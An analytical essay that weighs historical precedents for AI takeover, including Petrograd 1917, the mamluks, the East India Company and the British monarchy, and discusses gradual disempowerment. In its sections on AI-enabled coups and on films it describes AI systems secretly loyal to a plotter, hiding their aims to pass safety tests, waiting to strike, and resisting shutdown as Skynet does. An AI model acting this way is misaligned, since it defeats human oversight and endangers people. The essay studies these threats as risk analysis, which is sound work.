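James Miller's essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) collects dozens of historical precedents for AI disasters, and many fit this description. Four very different examples are a revolutionary party in Petrograd, slave soldiers in Egypt, foreign allies in China and a trading company in India. Miller wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, and the entries on these four cases cite no historians. The entries get the outlines right but omit some details that change what we can learn about AI from these cases.

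### Petrograd, 1917

After the tsar fell in March 1917, a Provisional Government ran Russia alongside the Petrograd Soviet, a council elected by workers and soldiers. The troops in Petrograd, the capital, mainly followed the Soviet. It had told them to obey the government's military orders only if these didn't conflict with its own, according to *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*, a historian's study.

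The Bolsheviks, the Marxist party led by Vladimir Lenin, joined a failed uprising in July, and the government jailed many of them. Weeks later, the army's high command tried to set up a military dictatorship. To defend themselves, the government and the Soviet freed the Bolshevik prisoners and let the party's supporters have weapons. About two months later, the Bolsheviks overthrew the government.

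According to encspb.ru's *October Revolution (October Armed Revolt) of 1917*, an entry in an encyclopaedia of St Petersburg, armed workers and soldiers took most of the city's bridges, the telegraph office and a railway station on 6 November. Overnight they took the post office, two more stations, the power station, the telephone exchange and the State Bank, and by morning they held the city. On 7 November the Petrograd Military Revolutionary Committee, which organised the revolt, announced in its proclamation *The Revolution has Triumphed* (1917) that it had cut off the telephones at the Winter Palace, where the ministers were sheltering. Its forces arrested the ministers early the next day. The operation killed 46 people, while the trams ran and the theatres stayed open.

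Miller concludes that a small, disciplined faction can push aside a larger but divided elite by controlling communications and transport, and that an AI could do the same to humans. But the Bolsheviks were the larger side in Petrograd, with more than 20,000 armed workers and much of a garrison of 150,000, against about 10,000 people on the government's side.

They also used the Soviet's authority. In late October a local organiser told a party meeting that people in his district would come out against the government if the Soviet asked them, but that few would for the party. Lenin wanted to attack at once. Leon Trotsky and others preferred to act through the Soviet, and some urged waiting for a pretext that would make the attack look like self-defence. The government supplied one by ordering troops to prepare to leave for the front. On 3 November the Soviet's military committee told the garrison's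 commander that its orders now overrode his.

Historians disagree about whether to call this a coup. Jacobin's *How the Bolsheviks Won* (2017) explains that Soviet historians saw a popular uprising, while Western historians most often saw a well-executed coup with little public support. Swain (2017), in *The Centenary of the Russian Revolution*, disputes the idea that it was largely a Bolshevik coup. Both accounts explain part of the outcome. Control of the telephone exchange helps explain why the Bolsheviks won so quickly, and the mood of the soldiers explains why so few people fought for the government.

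Holding the exchange didn't make people work for the Bolsheviks, though. The American journalist John Reed described 9 November in *The Committee for Salvation*, a chapter of his eyewitness account. Sixteen ministries were on strike. Railway workers and telegraphers refused to transmit the Bolsheviks' messages, and postmen wouldn't handle their mail. The prime minister, Alexander Kerensky, had the same problem. He escaped to the front, returned with about 700 men and lost within a week.

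### Slave soldiers who became sultans

The mamluks of Egypt are the closest of these cases to AI training, because their owners tried to create loyalty in them. The Ayyubid sultans bought boys from the steppe, converted them to Islam and trained them as elite cavalry. The boys had no relatives or land in Egypt, so they depended entirely on the ruler who had bought them.

Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died in November 1249, during a war against French crusaders that his mamluks helped to win. His son Turanshah arrived to take the throne and began giving the best positions to his own followers. In May 1250 his father's mamluks killed him. A mamluk officer, Aybak, was sultan by the end of the summer, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. Miller writes that the Ayyubid dynasty vanished from power within a few years, which is true of Egypt, but Ayyubid princes held parts of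 Syria for at least another decade.

The training had worked in one sense, since al-Salih's soldiers never overthrew him. They were loyal to him and to each other, but that loyalty didn't transfer to an heir who planned to replace them. A developer might likewise train an AI system that behaves well for years and learn little about what it would do if the company changed hands or decided to retire it. The case is much weaker evidence that an AI would want power, because the mamluks were men with ordinary human ambitions.

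Miller's essay also includes a contrasting case, the Janissaries. The Ottomans recruited them in a similar way, by taking boys from Christian families and raising them in barracks as the sultan's slaves. The Janissaries killed one reforming sultan and blocked another's military reforms, but they never replaced the dynasty, and Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826. A similar method of producing loyal soldiers thus led to a takeover in one state and to centuries of obstruction in another.

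### A general opens the pass

In April 1644 rebels captured Beijing, and the last Ming emperor to rule there killed himself. The Ming general Wu Sangui was holding Shanhai Pass, at the eastern end of the Great Wall, between the rebels and the Manchus. He joined the Manchus and let their army through, and together they defeated the rebels. The Manchus entered Beijing in June and soon enthroned their own child emperor there. Their dynasty, the Qing, lasted until 1912.

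Miller treats this as a model of an AI that people create to deal with an emergency and then can't remove. But nobody in China had created the Manchus, who were outside invaders like Cortés. They had been at war with the Ming since 1618 and already had their own state and emperor, so they would probably have kept attacking without Wu's invitation.

The emergency itself is a better match. Wu had to choose between two enemies within weeks, and others were slow to see the danger even afterwards. Ming loyalists in Nanjing sent envoys with gifts to thank the Manchus for beating the rebels, and the Manchus took Nanjing the following year. Wu prospered under the new dynasty and executed the last serious Ming claimant for it in 1662. He rebelled in 1673, when the court moved to take away his domain. By then the Qing had spent almost 30 years winning over Chinese officials and landowners, and they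 crushed the revolt by 1681.

### A company with an army

The East India Company received its English royal charter in 1600 and went to India to trade. Indian rulers tolerated it because it brought in silver. It hired soldiers to guard its forts and warehouses, and in 1757 about 3,000 of its troops, most of them Indian, defeated the much larger army of the nawab of Bengal at Plassey. The Company had secretly promised the throne to one of the nawab's commanders, who kept his men out of the fighting.

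In 1765 the Mughal emperor, after losing a war to the East India Company, gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Those taxes paid for more soldiers, who won more land to tax. Other rulers paid for Company troops to protect them from their neighbours, and when they fell behind on the payments, the Company often took territory instead. By the early 1800s the Company had an army of about 200,000.

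Miller treats this as a template for AI systems that people introduce to manage trade or logistics and that end up governing without a dramatic coup. The analogy fits well because conquest was not the Company's original plan, and its directors in London often complained about the cost of its wars. Its rise also shows how the losing side can become dependent by buying protection one year at a time.

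Unlike a misaligned AI, the Company had a superior that could overrule it. Parliament began to regulate the Company in 1773 and took away its territories in 1858, after a huge rebellion in India, though Indians didn't gain independence until 1947. In having a superior, the Company resembles an AI developer, which governments can still regulate, more than an AI system.

### The four cases side by side

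The answers to the five questions vary a good deal:

| Case | Where did the stronger party come from? | How large was its advantage? | Did the losers depend on it? | How fast did events move? | Could the losers reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd | Inside the country; the government freed and armed it | Large in the capital, uncertain elsewhere | Briefly, during the army's revolt | Two days in the capital, years elsewhere | No; Communist rule lasted until 1991 |
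| Mamluks | The dynasty bought and trained them | Large, because they were the core of the army | Heavily, in the middle of a war | About six months | Not in Egypt |
| Manchus | A rival state next door | Modest at first, larger as Chinese troops joined | Wu did in 1644; most others didn't | Weeks in Beijing, decades elsewhere | Only in 1912 |
| East India Company | Abroad, as a trader | Small at first, large by the early 1800s | Increasingly | About a century | Only in 1947, from the British state |

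The dates are again partly a matter of interpretation.

| Case | Danger starts to build | Point of no return | Main harm | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd | Spring 1917 | Perhaps 3 November, when the Soviet claimed command of the garrison | 7–8 November for the ministers, the civil war for everyone else | Late October, when a Bolshevik opponent of the plan all but revealed it in a newspaper |
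| Mamluks | 1240s, as al-Salih builds up the corps | Between November 1249 and May 1250 | May 1250, for the dynasty | Probably spring 1250 |
| Manchus | 1618 at the latest | Perhaps May 1644 for the north, later for the south | 1644 to the 1680s | Early as an enemy, too late as an ally |
| East India Company | By the 1750s | Perhaps 1765 for Bengal, later elsewhere | Spread over generations, including the Bengal famine of 1769–70 | From the 1760s in Bengal, later elsewhere |

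The mamluks and the Company match AI better than Cortés does on dependence, because those who lost power to them were relying on them for something important at the time. The cases are less consistent on whether the losers recognised the threat. The Provisional Government had about a week's public warning but still lost because its soldiers wouldn't defend it.

In all four cases the new rulers also needed the population they had taken over. Mamluk sultans lived off Egyptian farmers, the Qing governed through Chinese officials, and the Company drew most of its soldiers and taxes from India. This gave the rulers a reason to keep most people alive and gave those people some leverage. That dependence is probably part of the reason none of these takeovers was an existential catastrophe.

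### How often do coups succeed?

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They define a coup as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government. A coup succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the men who deposed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives a nearly identical success rate for 1950 to 2024 in the same dataset, with 245 successes in 491 attempts (49.9%).

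Half is a surprisingly high rate, but a plotter's chances at the outset are probably worse. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them as an excuse for repression, so a conspiracy that the police break up in its first week doesn't count as a failure. People who expect to lose also tend not to try, so they aren't counted either.

The definition also limits what we can infer about AI from the figure, because it excludes invasions, mass uprisings and sitting leaders who seize extra powers. Of the four historical cases, only the mamluks' clearly qualifies as a coup. Petrograd is arguable, and the Manchus and the Company don't qualify.

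A recent coup attempt in Niger shows that plotters can be armed, trained and already in the capital and still lose. On 29 August 2026, soldiers in Niamey fought for several hours against forces loyal to the country's military ruler, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). The defence ministry then said it had regained control. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) reports that Russian forces intervened.

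### Coups with AI in place of soldiers

A coup leader has to persuade soldiers to take part, and in established democracies soldiers almost never agree. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove the need to persuade them. It concerns systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that may be able to run robots in place of soldiers. The study identifies three risk factors.

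The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. In one of the study's scenarios, a country under threat rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but not taught which to obey when the two conflict. The head of state can then give an illegal order, and some of the robots will carry it out.

The second is secret loyalty. A chief executive who has replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the chief executive. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually the armed forces would buy systems that had it. According to the study, doing this unnoticed would still have been very difficult in 2025, because it took a lot of human work and the resulting deception was easy to discover.

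The third is exclusive access, where a few people have far stronger AI than everyone else. They could use it to design weapons or hack an army's robots. In another scenario, most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at the same time that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This resembles seizing the telephone exchange in earlier coups, except that the plotters can also control what the officers hear.

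According to the paper, takeovers by misaligned AI would follow much the same steps as coups by people using AI. The comparison is convincing for AI that is secretly loyal to someone, because it and a misaligned system would both have to pass safety tests while hiding their aims, gain control of something important and wait for a good moment to act. Audits for hidden goals could catch either. A coup could also lead to an AI takeover if its leader unknowingly relied on misaligned AI, won, and then lost power to it.

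The similarity is weaker at the start. A chief executive planning a coup can switch off the company's safeguards or dismiss the people who run them, whereas a misaligned AI has to get past safeguards that its developers want to keep. But a human plotter has to give instructions, which leave evidence and may reach someone who objects. If an AI became misaligned by accident, investigators would have no such instructions to find.

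### Who would still have to obey?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs five groups to cooperate: the garrison, the police, the telegraphers, the railway workers and the civil servants. If each is 87% likely to cooperate, independently, the coup has a 0.87⁵, or about 50%, chance of success, which is about the historical rate. If the plotters replace three of the groups with AI that always obeys them, their chance rises to 76%, and if they replace all five, nobody inside the state is left to refuse.

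Real groups watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, which is why coup leaders work so hard to look as if they have already won. But the example shows why AI could make coups more dangerous and also make past coups a poor guide. The 50% figure comes from plotters who needed other people, so we can't use it to predict how plotters would do without them.

The historical record remains relevant to a misaligned AI acting on its own for as long as people run the power stations and repair the machines. While they do, the AI could end up like the Bolsheviks on 9 November, who controlled the communications network but faced a workforce on strike. Unlike them, it might be able to wait until robots can do the work, as the AI in AI 2027 does.

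AI could also make coups harder, if it refused illegal orders more reliably than people do. Suppose five AI systems replace the five groups, and each has a 10% chance of obeying a plotter. If the systems are independent, the chance that all five obey is one in 100,000, but if they are copies of one model with the same flaw, they will obey or refuse together, so the chance is still 10%.

For this reason, Forethought recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent developers, and that no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Buying from different manufacturers wouldn't be enough if they all used the same developer's AI to design their products, because that AI could build the same secret loyalty into every product.

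## Which histories resemble a gradual loss of human control?

Historical cases of gradual disempowerment are hard to find, because most people who lost power lost it to a rival who was trying to take it. The East India Company, for example, took about a century to become the ruler of India, but it used an army. Gradual disempowerment requires neither an army nor anyone who wants to rule, because each replacement of people by AI makes sense to whoever pays for it.

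### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that markets, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mostly because these systems need people to run. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because they do useful work. Labour income has stayed at around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. People sometimes influence the economy on purpose, through strikes and boycotts, but they mostly influence it by working and shopping.

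States need people too. Citizens pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order. Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. An idea that ruins everyone who believes it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful a widespread idea can become.

AI could remove this dependence. Competition pushes companies to stop checking their AI's decisions, as in Sabien's example of the two investment firms, and rival states put governments under similar pressure. Even the expectation of automation can speed automation up. Students who think AI will soon do an accountant's job won't train as accountants, and the resulting shortage gives employers another reason to buy the AI. In one simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers in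 the early years would have good reason to think all was well.

Losses in one area then speed up losses in the others. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can buy food without wages, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. The companies can also spend their profits on weakening the tax and making automation popular, as tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes.

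The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people are rich but have little say, or absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Either could happen without any AI system disobeying its owner. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing such disempowerment.

The paper's argument is strongest on why people would lose leverage and weakest on what would follow. People whom nobody needs may still own property, vote and have legal protection. The paper gives reasons why each of these protections would come under pressure, but it can't show how much pressure they would withstand, a question historical cases could help answer.

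### Landowners in an industrial economy

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, offered the English aristocracy as a precedent in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Duvenaud fears that humans who nominally own a huge machine economy, but neither produce anything nor understand it, would be in a similarly weak position.

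*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025) explains how a class that starts with almost all the capital can lose its lead. The most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways. Landowners couldn't simply buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders found hard to judge. Some founders also needed only a small loan to buy a first factory or mine, and paid for the next one out of profits, so they never had to sell much of the business to richer investors.

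Suppose that land is worth 90 and gains 1% in value a year, while industry is worth 10 and gains 5%. After a century, the land is worth 243 and the industry 1,315. The landowners are 2.7 times richer than before, but their share of the total has fallen from 90% to 16%. If they had also owned half of the industry from the beginning, their share would be 58%.

Many British landowners owned some of the industry. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines, and other families collected royalties on coal or rent from growing cities. In the 1870s a few thousand families still owned most of the land in Britain. Cheap grain from North America then cut farm rents, and inheritance taxes followed. So the aristocracy kept much of its wealth for roughly a century after the first factories opened. Commenters under Millidge's post noted that the heirs of European nobles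 are still very rich on average. Others replied that this leaves out the noble families who lost everything to revolution or land reform.

Matthew Barnett drew a more optimistic lesson from the same history in a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper. The aristocracy lost relative power while everyone else gained enormously, and individual aristocrats didn't necessarily end up worse off. He thinks that peaceful trade could similarly benefit both humans and AI systems, and that AI systems may deserve moral consideration.

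However, industrialists had to eat and breathe, so an economy that suited them was at least habitable for aristocrats. An economy that suited AI systems might have no use for farmland or clean air. But humans might also have an advantage that aristocrats lacked. As one of Millidge's commenters pointed out, owners of well-aligned AI would be like aristocrats with their own share of factory managers and workers devoted to making them richer. Whether humans will have this advantage depends on how well alignment goes.

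### How kings became figureheads

Duvenaud's other example is the monarchy. A king starts out owning everything and having absolute power, and his successors end up opening hospitals. English kings were never quite that powerful, since they relied on their nobles and needed consent for many taxes from the Middle Ages onwards, but the loss was still dramatic. Its four dates are unusually far apart:

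| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Danger starts to build | 13th century | Kings come to need the consent of their leading subjects for new taxes |
| Point of no return | Probably 1689 | The Bill of Rights bars the king from raising taxes, or keeping an army in peacetime, without Parliament |
| Main harm (to royal power) | 1689 to the 1830s | No monarch vetoes a bill after 1708, and none dismisses a government after 1834 |
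| Recognition | By the 1640s for the king, much later for the public | Charles I goes to war with Parliament; in 1867 the journalist Walter Bagehot describes Britain as a disguised republic |

The execution of Charles I in 1649 can't have been the point of no return, because his son regained the throne in 1660. Whether 1689 was final is debatable, but nobody later came close to restoring a king who could rule without Parliament.

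A commenter on Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that the British monarchy's loss of power was not a "seamless, subtle process". Charles I was beheaded after trying to overrule Parliament, and James II was deposed after trying again. Louis XVI of France was also beheaded, and after that the remaining British kings gave way when Parliament asked. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of a few countries, followed by bloodless surrender in the rest.

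Denmark's history supports the objection. Peaceful handovers of royal power often took place soon after violent ones elsewhere. The Danish king gave up absolute rule without a fight in March 1848, but a revolution had broken out in Paris a month earlier and a crowd was marching to his palace.

The objection works less well for Britain after 1689. No king fought Parliament again, and the Crown lost its remaining powers one at a time, often through disuse. In 1760 George III handed the income from the Crown's lands to Parliament in return for a fixed annual payment. He still owned the land in name, and the arrangement was convenient for him. This is much closer to the gradual loss of control Duvenaud has in mind, but violence had already settled whether king or Parliament was supreme 70 years earlier. AI 2027 puts the violence last. Duvenaud also thinks the most likely future is one in which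 humanity goes some way towards gradual disempowerment before alignment fails or a faster takeover happens.

The monarchy's loss of power supports one part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Parliament gained power because kings needed money for wars and Parliament could refuse it. In the AI case, ordinary people are in Parliament's position, and the worry is that governments will stop needing the things people can refuse to provide, such as labor and taxes.

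The same commenter offered a gentler explanation: the best writers were commoners, and some kings and aristocrats read them and changed their minds. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, they might persuade humans to give up power in the same way. But Louis XVI's court put up with Voltaire partly because no one equally witty was defending the aristocracy. AI would make witty writing cheap, so groups defending human control might still hold people's attention even if they paid for only 1% of the content.

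### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues also point to rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or another resource and little from taxing their citizens. Such a government can ignore most people and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI companies become the main taxpayers, any country could end up in this position. Duvenaud makes the more general argument that being needed limits how bad people's lives can get.

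The evidence on oil is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it remained one. So oil probably does more to help rulers who already have little opposition than to destroy working democracies.

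The link between taxes and representation is also looser than "no taxation without representation" suggests. Saudi Arabia tripled its value-added tax in 2020 without giving its citizens an elected parliament. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that taxation is the crucial link, and puts more weight on people's ability to rebel or stop working. Iran's revolution supports his view. The Shah's government relied largely on oil revenue, but it needed workers to pump the oil, and in late 1978 they went on strike. Exports collapsed, and the Shah left the country in January 1979.

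However, people whose work is needed can still lack political power. Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but have almost no political power. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on the people they enslaved. Work gives people leverage only if they can withhold it without ruinous punishment, which requires numbers, organisation or legal rights. Duvenaud's claim is too strong as history, but the weaker claim that losing economic value removes one important source of leverage still holds.

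Oil states resemble relative disempowerment more than absolute disempowerment. Many Gulf citizens have little say in government but receive free healthcare, subsidies and secure public jobs. Their rulers are human, belong to the same society and still need people to staff the police and the army. An AI-funded state with automated police would have fewer reasons to be generous.

Norway's experience suggests that it helps to have strong institutions before the oil money arrives. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) similarly argues for taxing AI use now, before governments lose their incentive to care about citizens. But a government that raised most of its revenue this way would depend on AI much as others depend on oil. Davidson suggests reducing this danger by giving people some of the tax revenue as capital, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend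 only the returns. They would then have an income that didn't depend on next year's budget, although the state would still have to protect their property.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, accepts that job losses could concentrate power in very few hands, but he doubts that they would disempower everyone. If AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, the income goes to their owners. If the systems do earn wages, competition between easily made copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left.

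Davidson also asks how the American and Chinese presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control. If alignment is solved, they can have truthful AI advisers who warn them well in advance, and only a few dozen people need to agree. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

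Kulveit replied that owning something in name often gives a person little control over it. Medieval kings had a real say in what the predecessors of Britain's tax authority collected, and they could spend the money. The authority is now called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king has neither power. Similarly, an AI that worked for a government might serve the institution, while the official in charge signed whatever it produced. An AI that served the president personally would avoid this problem, but it would turn a republic into a dictatorship.

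On culture, Davidson argued that humans with money would still decide what sold. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. He said anonymous accounts run by people with hardly any money can influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson pointed out that Musk is still exceptionally productive, and that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. Both points are fair, but ownership may not help much if the owners are companies competing for clicks.

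One of Kulveit's co-authors described how leaders might knowingly give up power. A ruler could accept a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. Once some people made such deals, others would have to do the same or fall behind. Davidson conceded that competition could push people to hand control to badly aligned AI even if humans stayed rich, but he considers AI that actively seeks power a much bigger danger.

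Davidson seems right that *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't show how the last few powerful people would lose their position if their AI were truthful and loyal. For everyone else, losing all influence to a small elite with AI might feel much the same as losing it to AI. But the difference affects whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe, because a human elite could later decide to share its power, or its members could fall out.

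He also thinks society can wait, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand and fix once it has begun. Whether waiting is safe depends on when the point of no return comes. Mowshowitz quotes an early 2025 estimate by a researcher known as davidad, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control could be one to five years away and human extinction 10 to 20. These are one person's guesses, but if they are right, people who waited for unmistakable harm would act about a decade too late.

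### Greenhouse gases and warheads

Kasirzadeh's comparisons for the accumulative route, the build-up of greenhouse gases and of nuclear weapons, have no ruling class.

Greenhouse gas emissions are a good match for the slow build-up of small harms. There is no enemy to defeat, no single flight or power station causes dangerous warming, and each is useful to somebody, yet the total keeps rising. But the accumulative hypothesis also needs a threshold at which society suddenly fails. Most climate damage grows steadily, because warming is roughly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. Ice sheets and some ecosystems may have such thresholds, but they are only part of the effects of climate change.

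People recognised climate change decades ago, so it is a poor example of a danger that goes unnoticed. The chemist Charles Keeling began continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in Hawaii in 1958, and most of the world's governments signed a climate treaty in 1992. Annual emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half, and people have struggled to agree on who should pay to solve the problem. AI may be harder still, because no single measure could track lost jobs, disinformation and weaker oversight together.

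The nuclear build-up was gradual, but it could have ended in a sudden war. It is also an encouraging case, because treaties and the end of the Cold War cut the world's warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. Those are still enough to cause a global disaster, so the danger has shrunk by less than the number of warheads.

Cutting nuclear arsenals was easier than cutting back on AI would be. Warheads are expensive to maintain and have no everyday use, so destroying thousands of them saved money and inconvenienced hardly anyone. Inspectors could also count missiles and silos. A country that removed AI from its hospitals and tax offices would lose services people used every day, and inspectors would have trouble checking whether a rival had done the same.

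### What the frog did

Kasirzadeh also calls the accumulative route a "boiling frog scenario", after the story that a frog will jump out of hot water but stay in slowly warming water until it dies.

Physiologists tested the boiling frog story in the 19th century. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz, while looking for the location of the soul, heated water by nearly 4°C a minute. Normal frogs tried to escape at about 25°C, but frogs whose brains he had removed stayed where they were. Three years later A. Heinzmann reported that even a normal frog would stay put if he heated the water slowly enough, by less than 0.2°C a minute over an hour and a half. Modern biologists don't believe the popular story. Victor Hutchison, a University of Oklahoma zoologist who studied how much heat amphibians can tolerate, said that a frog becomes more and more active as the water warms and will get out of the container if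 it can.

So the boiling-frog story is probably false for frogs, and even if it were true, it would prove nothing about people. The frogs that reliably sat still had no brains, so they are a poor model for a society that can notice a danger through newspapers and respond through elections. The experiments do suggest that it is more useful to ask whether those affected by a change can notice it and escape than whether the change is slow.

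Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related criticism of both Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment*. He says their scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the decline, and show society sliding into disaster without meaningful opposition. In practice, people who lose their jobs or influence are likely to organise. He adds that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden social break, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

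Jedlička is right about the missing opposition, but somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that companies and rival states would undermine it. The English monarchy fits his account better than theirs, because Charles I saw what was happening and raised an army. Charles still lost, so opposition makes a smooth decline less likely but doesn't guarantee a better result.

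### Electricity and the case for slow adjustment

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, instead compares AI to electricity and argues that slow change gives society time to adapt. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factories took around 40 years to get the full benefit. At first, many owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

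Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, for similar reasons. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators before it can rely on it. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI systems. They also doubt that competition always favours recklessness. Uber and Cruise gave up on self-driving cars after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo kept going.

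Early figures on AI use can support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A year later, the economists who ran the survey put the figures at about 55% of adults and between 5% and 6% of working hours. People have tried AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors, but most work is still done without it.

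The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic in 2026, mostly due to AI, is harder to fit into a 40-year timetable. Anthropic is an extreme case, because its staff build the tools they use and can reorganise their work around them without permission. Its experience shows that the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe come from particular organisations and rules, and that adoption can be very fast without them. It is weak evidence of how soon a hospital or a tax office will follow.

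Steady technical progress can also lead to sudden replacement. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives an economic model with two possible paths. On one, each firm gradually replaces some of its workers. On the other, firms use either only people or only machines, and the industry switches once machines become cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that an all-human firm can make a product for $10 and an all-machine firm can make it for $12, with the machine firm's cost falling by 10% a year. That cost is $10.80 after one year and $9.72 after two, so the human firms go out of business in the second year, even though the machine firm's cost fell at the same rate in both years.

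Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, 40 years is long enough for people to become completely dependent on a technology. People did become dependent on electricity, but it didn't disempower them, because factories still needed workers and electric motors made no decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's main disagreement with *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore about whether AI will leave people with work that matters. They think supervising AI will be such work, while Kulveit and colleagues fear AI will do too much, too quickly, for anyone to supervise properly.

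As AI spreads, electrification will look like the better analogy if labour's share of income stays near 60% and human supervisors regularly overrule their AI systems for good reasons. If that share falls steeply and supervisors approve nearly everything, the landowners and the oil states would look like better analogies. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking several measures of this kind, including how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

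## Which films, fables and thought experiments fit, and do they sway opinion?

A story can make clear what someone is claiming about an AI disaster, including how fast it would come and who or what would cause it. It can't show that AI is likely to behave in a particular way, because its events are invented. Historians can check how long factories took to adopt electric motors, but they have no such evidence for how Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, turned on its makers.

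| Story | Time course | Adversary | Claim about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Sudden revolt, then a long war | One military AI | An AI may attack people who could switch it off |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Years of growing dependence, then a sudden revolt | A whole class of artificial workers | Workers who do everything can also take everything |
| The sorcerer's apprentice (1797) | Minutes | None, only an obedient tool | People may start something they can't stop |
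| The paperclip maximiser | Usually fast | One AI that doesn't care about people | A very intelligent system can have a worthless goal |
| "The Machine Stops" (1909) | Generations of dependence, then collapse | None | People may forget how to live without the technology |
| The Polity novels | Slow and mostly peaceful | AIs that govern better than people | People may give up power willingly |
| Stuart Russell's aliens | Decades of warning, then an arrival | A superior civilisation | People should prepare before a more capable mind exists |

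### Robots in revolt

In *Terminator 2* (1991), the American military puts Skynet in charge of its nuclear weapons. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators try to turn it off, and it fires missiles at Russia so that the Russian reply will kill its enemies at home. The motive makes sense, and in Saklakov's model an AI that expects to win also has a reason to fight people who might shut it down. But the films assume that an AI would acquire this motive in a moment and act on it immediately. Attacking that soon would be foolish, because a nuclear war would wreck the power stations and chip factories that Skynet needs. The AI in AI 2027 waits longer before acting.

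The humanoid soldiers are harder to defend. In *Domination*, an essay on AI risk, the lawyer Matthew Butterick calls them economically irrational, since an AI could fight with simpler and cheaper weapons. He calls this the "Skynet fallacy" and argues that filmmakers' version of AI is inherently unlikely because they choose whatever is interesting to watch.

That inference goes too far, because a filmmaker's taste for excitement makes a film useless as evidence but doesn't make its events improbable. The first film also explains why the Terminator looks human, since it has to get into the shelters where people are hiding. Many of Skynet's other machines are tanks and aircraft. A real AI might not have to build humanoid robots, because companies already make them for workplaces designed around human bodies.

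Butterick finds HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, more believable. HAL can't move around, so it has to work through the ship's systems and the astronauts, and it needs the astronauts to trust it. Butterick expects a real AI to use people in much the same way, and to avoid obvious trouble for a long time.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its robots are living creatures that a factory makes from artificial flesh. They are so cheap that people stop working and eventually stop having children, while governments buy robots as soldiers. After a scientist makes some of them more like humans, the robots revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

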